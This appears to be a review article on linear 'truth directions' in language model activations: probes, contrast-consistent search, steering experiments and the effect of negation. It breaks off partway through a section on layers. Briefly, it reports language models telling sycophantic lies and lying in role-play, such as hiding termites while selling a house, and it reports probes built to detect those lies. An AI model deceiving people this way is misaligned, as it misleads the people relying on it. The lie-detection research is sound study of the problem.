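# Linear representations of truth in language models and their origin in co-occurrence statistics

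## What truth, linear directions and co-occurrence mean here

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. Nobody labels the sentences in that writing as true or false, but when researchers feed a trained model short factual statements and record the numbers it computes while processing them, true and false statements often end up on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Researchers call the direction across this boundary, from false to true, a truth direction. Explanations of where it comes from start with co-occurrence statistics, which describe which words, and which statements, appear near each other in the training text.

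### How a sentence becomes activations

Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Every layer then computes two updates and adds them to the vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this step, for token i at layer l, as

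h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

The term a comes from attention, the part of the layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The term f comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. The running vector h is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, an activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers below have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew out what follows from this. A vector that one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer subtracts it. One could also rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So the architecture gives no special meaning to,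 say, the 1,000th number in an activation, and it makes sense to look for directions that combine many numbers. (This algebra leaves aside normalisation layers, steps that rescale an activation to a fixed length before the next computation.)

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The score is the dot product of the last token's activation and the scored token's output vector, called its unembedding. To take a dot product, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

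Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the activation over "Chicago" therefore cannot depend on the word "Canada" or reflect that the statement is false. Only the activation over the last token can depend on the whole statement, which is the basic reason for reading the last token.

Some experimental evidence also supports the choice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, a prompt asking it to label the Chicago statement TRUE or FALSE. They reran the prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. If the replacement moved the model towards TRUE, the original activation mattered to the answer. This happened in three places: over the city's name, over the end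 of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and over the end of the prompt, where the model produces its label. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations at the end of the statement hold its truth value, and they took their measurements over the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the main variation sometimes reflected the word itself, with every statement ending in "China" in one cluster. However, the 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern of effects for cities but not for Spanish–English translations.

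### Linear probes, with an example in two dimensions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations in order to predict a label. For an activation x it computes

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ converts w · x + b into a probability. The probe predicts "true" when w · x + b is above zero. The points where it equals zero form the flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to that boundary.

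Suppose each activation had only two numbers. In the invented data below, truth adds (2, 0) to an activation, and naming a European country adds (2, 2).

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) | Score with w = (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid is in Spain | true | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 | 3 |
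| Chicago is in Canada | false | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

One way to choose w is to subtract the average false activation, (1, 2), from the average true one, (3, 2), which gives (2, 0). Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, and here it recovers exactly what truth adds to the activation. But it gives the Tokyo and Hanoi statements the same score, because naming a European country also raises the first number. The weights (1, −1) cancel that effect and separate the true statements from the false ones. With b = 0, the probe gives both true statements a probability of 0.73 and both false ones 0.27. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting w and b, tends towards this second direction. Which direction is better depends on whether one wants to sort statements or find out what truth adds to the activation.

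A common measure of how well a probe separates true from false items is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one, with ties counting half. The weights (1, −1) order all four true–false pairs in the table correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The weights (2, 0) get three right and tie on one, for 0.875. The second number alone, with weights (0, 1), gives 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Flipping (1, −1) to (−1, 1) would give 0, because every false item would score above every true one. An AUROC far below 0.5, unlike one close to it, therefore means that the probe separates the items well but with the labels reversed.

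### Two versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The weak form is that a linear probe can read the concept off the activations. The strong form is that the model stores the concept as a direction and that later layers use this direction to produce the output. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction between the "formation" and the "use" of a representation, and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

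Researchers in this field also use "weak" for the claim that some features are linear and "strong" for the claim that all of them are. They have found evidence against the claim that all features are linear, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls that claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether truth is one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues add that any answer is specific to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

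Reading a concept linearly and storing it linearly are different things even on paper. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum of features,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text and aⱼ is the vector that the feature contributes. A probe vector bᵢ reads feature i if bᵢ · x comes out close to zᵢ. Substituting the sum for x gives

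bᵢ · x = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

So the probe works when bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and the dot product of bᵢ with every other feature's vector is close to 0. In the example above, half of (1, −1) meets both conditions, because its dot product is 1 with truth's vector (2, 0) and 0 with the European vector (2, 2). This works even though the two feature vectors are not at right angles to each other.

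Garg and colleagues also prove that storing features as directions does not guarantee that a linear probe can read them accurately. If at most k of the m features are active in any one text, some non-linear method can recover them all from about k·log(m/k) dimensions, but linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k².

The opposite mistake, probably more common in practice, is to conclude from a successful probe that the model uses the probe's direction. Information can be present in an activation without affecting the model's later computation. Researchers test for use by intervening, often by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. The best vector to add need not be the best probe. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that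 the two are different mathematical objects, which behave differently when the coordinates change. For example, doubling the first number of every activation in the table would change truth's contribution from (2, 0) to (4, 0), while the probe giving the same scores would change from (1, −1) to (½, −1).

### What counts as true

In the experiments, a statement counts as true if it is labeled "true", and people produce the labels. Marks and Tegmark used a geographical database to write one true and one false sentence for each large city. For their Spanish vocabulary statements, one of them deleted ambiguous words from the list by hand. They restrict "truth" to whether a plain declarative sentence is factually correct. This excludes answers to questions, insincere opinions, and obedience to instructions such as "answer this incorrectly".

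They concede that labels of this kind cannot separate "true" from "widely believed" or "uncontroversial", because their true statements are also widely believed and uncontroversial. The labels can separate "true" from "likely to appear in text". For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to the sentence is 0.85, but it is −0.63 when "not" is inserted into the same statements. For example, the model ranks France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

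The theoretical work needs a definition of truth that depends only on the text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies artificial training data in which each subject, such as "the capital of France", has one correct attribute, such as "Paris", and random attributes sometimes replace it. The true attribute is then the one that most often follows the subject. This definition agrees with human labels for the capital of France. It disagrees with them wherever an error is more common in writing than the correction, because the error then counts as true by frequency even though people label it false. Results about one definition therefore apply to the other only as far as the training text is mostly right.

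### Two kinds of co-occurrence

The older and better-studied kind of co-occurrence is between words. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear within the same short window of text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. If the words appeared independently, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures the departure from this:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P_ij / (P_i P_j) ]

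A positive value means that the words appear together more often than chance predicts, and a negative value means that they appear together less often. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* uses a small set of counts from Wikipedia, with 11,716 co-occurrences in all. The values for three of its word pairs, using base-2 logarithms, are as follows:

| Pair | Times together | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
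| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| information, data | 3,982 | 3,730 | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| cherry, pie | 442 | 21 | 20.8 | 4.38 |
| cherry, computer | 2 | 207 | 0.01 | −6.7 |

"Information" and "data" occur together nine times as often as "cherry" and "pie", but those first two words are so frequent in this sample that chance accounts for nearly all of their co-occurrences. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is also known to be inflated for rare words. For example, "strawberry" and "sugar" have a PMI of 5.51 based on only 19 co-occurrences.

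Counts like these are directly linked to next-word prediction. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which looks up a vector for the current token and immediately compares it with the unembeddings. The model's only input is the current token, so it can learn only co-occurrence between neighbouring words. At best, its output approximates the logarithm of how often each token follows the current one.

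The second kind of co-occurrence is between the truth values of statements, whatever words they contain. Suppose one in ten statements in a collection of documents is false. If errors fell at random, both statements would be false in about one in a hundred pairs from the same document. If the actual figure were three in a hundred, false statements would cluster, and the same formula would give log₂ 3, or about 1.6. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis, as Ravfogel and colleagues call it, is that true statements in natural text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

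Counting words requires only the text, but counting how often false statements appear near each other also requires knowing which statements are false. The training loss doesn't contain that information. It rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever people wrote, even when it is false. So why would learning to predict the next word produce a direction for truth?

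## Evidence that true and false statements separate along a direction

The easiest evidence to obtain for a truth direction is decoding, in which a probe separates true from false statements of the same kind as its training data. Good decoding shows that the activations contain something that correlates with truth in that dataset, which could be truth itself, how common a sentence is, or how closely a city and a country are associated. Transfer to another topic is a stricter test. If a probe trained on statements about cities also separates true from false statements about Spanish words, it must be using something that correlates with truth in both datasets, which rules out anything specific to cities.

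Neither result shows that the model uses the direction. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as steering. The other two tests are also necessary, because shifting activations along a direction that separates true from false statements poorly can still change the output.

Most of the basic evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models now several generations old. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined how well those findings generalize.

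### Classifying statements on a new topic

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a dataset of 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they started from a table of facts and made each false statement by swapping in a value from another row, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They recorded activations from two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, trained a classifier on five topics, and tested it on the sixth.

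Using each model's best layer, the classifier labeled 71% of statements correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, where guessing would give 50%. LLaMA-2's accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities, perhaps because its training text contained more about cities. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%, so its activations contained information that its answers did not reflect. The classifier's scores could also rank statements differently from the model's sentence probabilities. OPT-6.7b gave the false statement "The Earth is flat" a higher probability (about 5 in 10 million) than the true statement "The world is round and rotates" (about 3 in 100 billion), but the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62.

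*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) repeated the main experiment with the same two models and found only minor deviations. However, the classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers, which can learn curved boundaries, so the experiment does not show that truth has a direction. Accuracy also fell to between 56% and 64% on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, although some of these were hard to label. For example, the human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

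### Contrast-consistent search

A classifier trained on human labels may learn what people call true, including their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to the same question.

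For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activation over the last token of each. The two activations differ in an obvious way, since the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

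consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Here is how five possible outputs for the question about cats would score:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
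| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The confidence loss stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.75. The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method finds an axis without determining which end is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one.

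Tests of the unsupervised method covered six models and ten datasets, which included sentiment, news topics and common sense as well as factual questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. For GPT-J, the only one of the six with the architecture of most current language models, the corresponding figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%. So the activations contained more linearly readable information than the unsupervised method recovered.

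The main objection is that the loss is not specific to truth. Any property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy it equally well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises this objection, noting that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This made little difference to most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They had expected the drop because a model that imitates text should predict more false statements after false ones. Azaria and Mitchell considered a different pattern, in which a writer follows "The sun orbits the Earth" by explaining that this is an old misconception.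 Under either pattern, tracking whether the last statement was true would help a model predict the next word.

### Steering attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, went beyond reading activations and also changed them. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each add a vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe to the output of every head in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question–answer pairs built from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. A second probe, constrained to be at right angles to the first, still did better than chance, so even in one head the information was not confined to a single direction.

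They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model was writing its answer, changed the output of each one:

new output = old output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. They compared several choices of θ, tuning α for each, and used other language models to judge the answers:

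| Direction added | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| CCS | 34.7% | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| Difference between true and false means | 45.1% | 42.3% |

A push in a random direction did almost nothing, so the gain depends on the direction. Taking the direction from the difference of means gave about three times as much improvement as taking it from the probe's weights, even though only the probe's weights were fitted to separate the two classes.

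These gains are hard to interpret. The best setting for the difference of means was α = 20, which shifts the activations in each selected head by 20 standard deviations, far outside their usual range. The reply "I have no comment" also counts as truthful, and stronger steering produced more of these replies. For Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. In a comparison using 5% of the questions, 49.1% of LLaMA-7B's answers were truthful with steering, compared with 49.5% when the prompt included example answers. Steering in that comparison barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, which went from 25.7% to 25.9%.

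The same directions raised accuracy on three other benchmarks, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects).

### Simple statements and the truth direction in LLaMA-2

TruthfulQA mixes truth with misconceptions, evasions and question answering. Marks and Tegmark instead chose statements so simple that the model would almost certainly get them right, to study how it represents truth when its ability is not in doubt. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Besides the statements about cities and Spanish words, they wrote 1,980 comparisons of the form "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and another 1,980 with "smaller". They made further datasets by negating the city and Spanish statements and by joining two city statements with "and" or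 "or".

Much of the work went into removing shortcuts. If the researchers had picked the wrong countries uniformly at random, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, because China has so many large cities, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the word. They therefore drew each false country with the same frequency as it had among the true statements. In the "and" sentences, each of the two statements is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so half of the sentences are true. To check that the results held on less uniform material, they also tested on three collections by other researchers, the largest with 31,960 statements.

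#### Principal components

They first examined the activations with principal component analysis rather than a probe. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It uses no labels, which avoids a weakness of linear probes, since a probe has thousands of weights and can fit almost any labeling of a few hundred statements.

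When Marks and Tegmark plotted the first two principal components for the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements in the curated datasets formed separate groups. This is partly by design, since statements within each dataset differ in little apart from truth. More informatively, the first component for the cities dataset also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including some of the messy ones.

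In the number comparisons, whether true and false statements separated, and in which direction, depended on the size of the model. In the 7B model, the activations grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in both the "larger" and "smaller" datasets, but in opposite directions. A direction for "the first number is bigger" would produce this pattern, because the first number is bigger in true "larger" statements and in false "smaller" statements. The two datasets separated in the same direction only in the 70B model. Adding "not" to a statement creates a similar mismatch.

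#### The mass-mean probe

To estimate a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark used the mass-mean probe, the same difference of means that worked best for Li and colleagues. After centring the data, they compute

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(x) = σ(θ · x)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements and σ is again the logistic function. This version can sort statements poorly when another feature overlaps with truth, as naming a European country did in the earlier two-dimensional example. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they add a correction:

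p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the numbers in the activations vary together within each class. In the two-dimensional example, θ was (2, 0), and the European feature made both numbers rise and fall together. If each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, then Σ has 1.1 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and the corrected vector Σ⁻¹θ is about (10.5, −9.5). This points in nearly the same direction as (1, −1), so the probe can use it to sort statements well while keeping (2, 0) as its estimate of the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that, if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the corrected vector points in the direction that logistic regression would find with unlimited data.

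#### Transfer, and the control for probable text

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the two sets of number comparisons and tested them on the Spanish–English statements. The probes labeled more than 95% of these statements correctly for both the 13B and the 70B model, whether they were trained with logistic regression, CCS or the mass-mean method. This is probably the most impressive transfer result in the paper, because the datasets share neither a topic nor a template. Transfer was generally better in larger models. It also improved when the training data paired statements with their opposites, because the pairing cancels out features like "the first number is bigger".

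Text probability alone cannot explain the probes' transfer results. Marks and Tegmark tested this with a dataset called "likely", which contains 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text generated by LLaMA-13B. Each piece ends in either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the Spanish–English statements, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. But they did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable, such as negated statements. The probes trained on true and false statements could still be detecting a related property, such as whether a statement is widely believed.

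#### Making the model treat false statements as true

For the interventions, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labeled Spanish–English examples followed by a new statement, and measured the probability of the label TRUE minus that of FALSE. They then added θ to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled θ so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Writing D for the average difference in probability, the effect on false statements is

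effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If the shift raised D for false statements to 0.56, the effect would be 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the shift did not change D for false statements, and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
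| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
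| "Likely" | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities can make the 13B model label a wrong Spanish translation as TRUE almost as confidently as it labels a right one. Across all the truth datasets, mass-mean directions affected the output more than the alternatives in 14 of 16 comparisons, even though the probes classify the Spanish–English statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether its direction affects the output.

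The mass-mean direction in the "likely" rows came from nonfactual text and classifies truth badly, yet it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model. In the 70B model, its effect was larger than that of the direction from cities (0.68 against 0.58). Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish–English statements, the only ones they used for these interventions. Negated statements would have been a better test. The interventions show that the model's labels depend on these directions, but not that the directions represent truth rather than plausibility. The evidence against plausibility comes from the transfer experiments.

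### Training on many datasets, and newer models

How well a probe transfers depends heavily on its training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, as Li and colleagues had done, and tested it on eight other datasets. Its accuracy was close to 50% on some, so a probe can do well on a popular benchmark while learning mostly its peculiarities. Training on more than 40 datasets instead improved transfer. This fits the number-comparison example, since a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset is unlikely to do so in all of them.

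Results on newer models look similar. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports near-perfect scores (above 0.95) for probes on Llama-3.3-70B when training and test data come from the same domain. But probes trained on sycophantic lies, or on lies in a setting that inverts the usual expectations, failed on datasets for other types of truth, where the inverted-expectations probe had an AUROC of only about 0.28. Training on all the domains together gave high scores on each. A shared direction therefore exists, although this result is closer to decoding than to transfer, because no domain was new to the probe.

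*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also compares chat models with their base versions, which have only learned to predict text. Transfer between sycophantic lies and other types of truth was substantially better in the base models. At least part of the failure to transfer therefore comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so an explanation based on text statistics does not have to account for that part.

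*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement, but less well to MMLU and TriviaQA. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which covers Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo models, argues that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

### True, false and neither

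All of these methods treat every statement as either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object that a model may have no information about whether a statement is true. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for classifying it as false. A two-class probe must still label the statement true or false. They also question whether human labels match what the model has learned, and whether the last token is always the right one to probe.

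To test the objection, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They used 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they let the two-class probes abstain. They used conformal prediction to turn each statement's score into a set of plausible labels, and counted any set without exactly one label as "neither". Even so, the mass-mean probe and similar methods often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. Their own probe, which examines every token and learns separate directions for true, false and neither, was more accurate and transferred better to other datasets.

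This is good evidence that a low score on a truth probe need not mean "false". It is less clear that the model represents "neither" as a third truth value, because the invented statements contain unfamiliar names, which a probe could detect without any information about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that these statements need further validation as a stand-in for missing knowledge.

They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites. If they were, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1) of −1, but the actual values were less negative. The effective rank was 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas it would be close to 1 if the two directions lay on a single line.

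However, some of this follows from using three classes. If true, false and neither sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the direction that best picks out each class runs from the centre towards its corner. The directions for true and false then meet at 120 degrees and have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The usual entropy-based formula gives an effective rank of 1.93 for this arrangement too, though the match may be a coincidence. True and false still differ along a single direction, the edge of the triangle that joins them. The finding is therefore compatible with a truth direction in the sense of Marks and Tegmark, as long as it is applied only to statements the model has information about.

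Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's steering experiment challenges the mass-mean probe more directly. They shifted the activation just before the answer, for example at the end of "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the log-probability of "Latvia" than that of a random alternative. On their standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for their own "true" direction and 0.16 for the mass-mean direction. These results are not comparable with Marks and Tegmark's because both the scale and the task differ: a sentence that stops at "in" is not yet true or false. The mass-mean direction may matter more for judging a finished statement than for completing one. A probe that models polarity separately from truth reached 0.41, almost as much as their own, despite classifying and transferring less well.

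## How negation, layer and task change the truth direction

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is a simple check on what a probe has learned. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this check on Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. They retrained it on the 60-layer LLaMA-30B, using statements that were almost all affirmative. They then tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

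| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, with negated company statements added to the training data | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Company statements | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated company statements | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated company statements, with negated facts added to the training data | 60% | 63% | 57% |

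Adding some negations to the training data, along with the affirmative version of every test statement, helped surprisingly little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different material. A classifier that had found nothing relevant would score about 50% on negated facts. This one scored 37%, so it was detecting something that correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones.

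### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions that affirmative statements alone cannot tell apart. They took statements on six topics, including cities and Spanish words from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and paired each with its negation. They then recorded activations over the last token at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and approximated each one as

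a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. Along the polarity-dependent direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie further out than false ones, but with negated statements the order is reversed. Ordinary least squares finds the t_G and t_P that best fit the activations.

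As an invented example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5). "Paris is not in Japan" is true and negated, so its activation is (1, 0) − (0, 1.5) = (1, −1.5). Each score below is the dot product of an activation and a direction.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score with t_G | Score with t_P | Score with t_G + t_P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
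| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.5) | −1 | −2.25 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | 1 | −2.25 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | −1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

A mass-mean probe trained on the two affirmative sentences finds the direction t_G + t_P. It separates those sentences by a wide margin but scores the false negated sentence above the true one. When t_G and t_P are at right angles, as here, the probe gives a true negated statement a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|² and a false one the negative of that. If t_P is longer, it therefore scores false negated statements above true ones, and if the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate them. If t_G is longer, the probe works on negated statements too, but with a smaller margin than on affirmative ones.

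In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, even on topics that Bürger and colleagues had left out of the training data. To isolate the variation related to truth, they also averaged the activations of true and false statements separately within each dataset. Two principal components accounted for more than 60% of this variation and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P, but they accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Adding German translations and sentences with "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. The results were similar in five other models, including the base version of LLaMA3-8B, so they do not depend on chat training.

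The product τ·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Japan. So t_P tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". In Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, true statements separate from false ones along t_G but not along t_P. This fits the same reading, because no number belongs with another in the way that Paris belongs with France. Bürger and colleagues instead interpret this result as a sign that the model does not always classify a statement as affirmative or negated.

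They also built a classifier that learns t_G, then sets a threshold that can vary with polarity. In role-play scenarios where LLaMA3-8B-Instruct sometimes lied, such as selling a house with termites, it sorted 104 unambiguous replies into lies and honest answers with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But although true and false statements about cities separated perfectly along t_G, the classifier labeled about 200 false ones as true because the threshold it had learned from other topics was in the wrong place.

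Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth-related subspace has at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions from the activations, a probe trained on statements about cities could still separate the true ones from the false ones, but it no longer generalized to other topics.

### From early layers to late ones

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer in each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (April 2026) trained probes at every layer of four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

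A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements about cities, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probe transferred well to negated statements.

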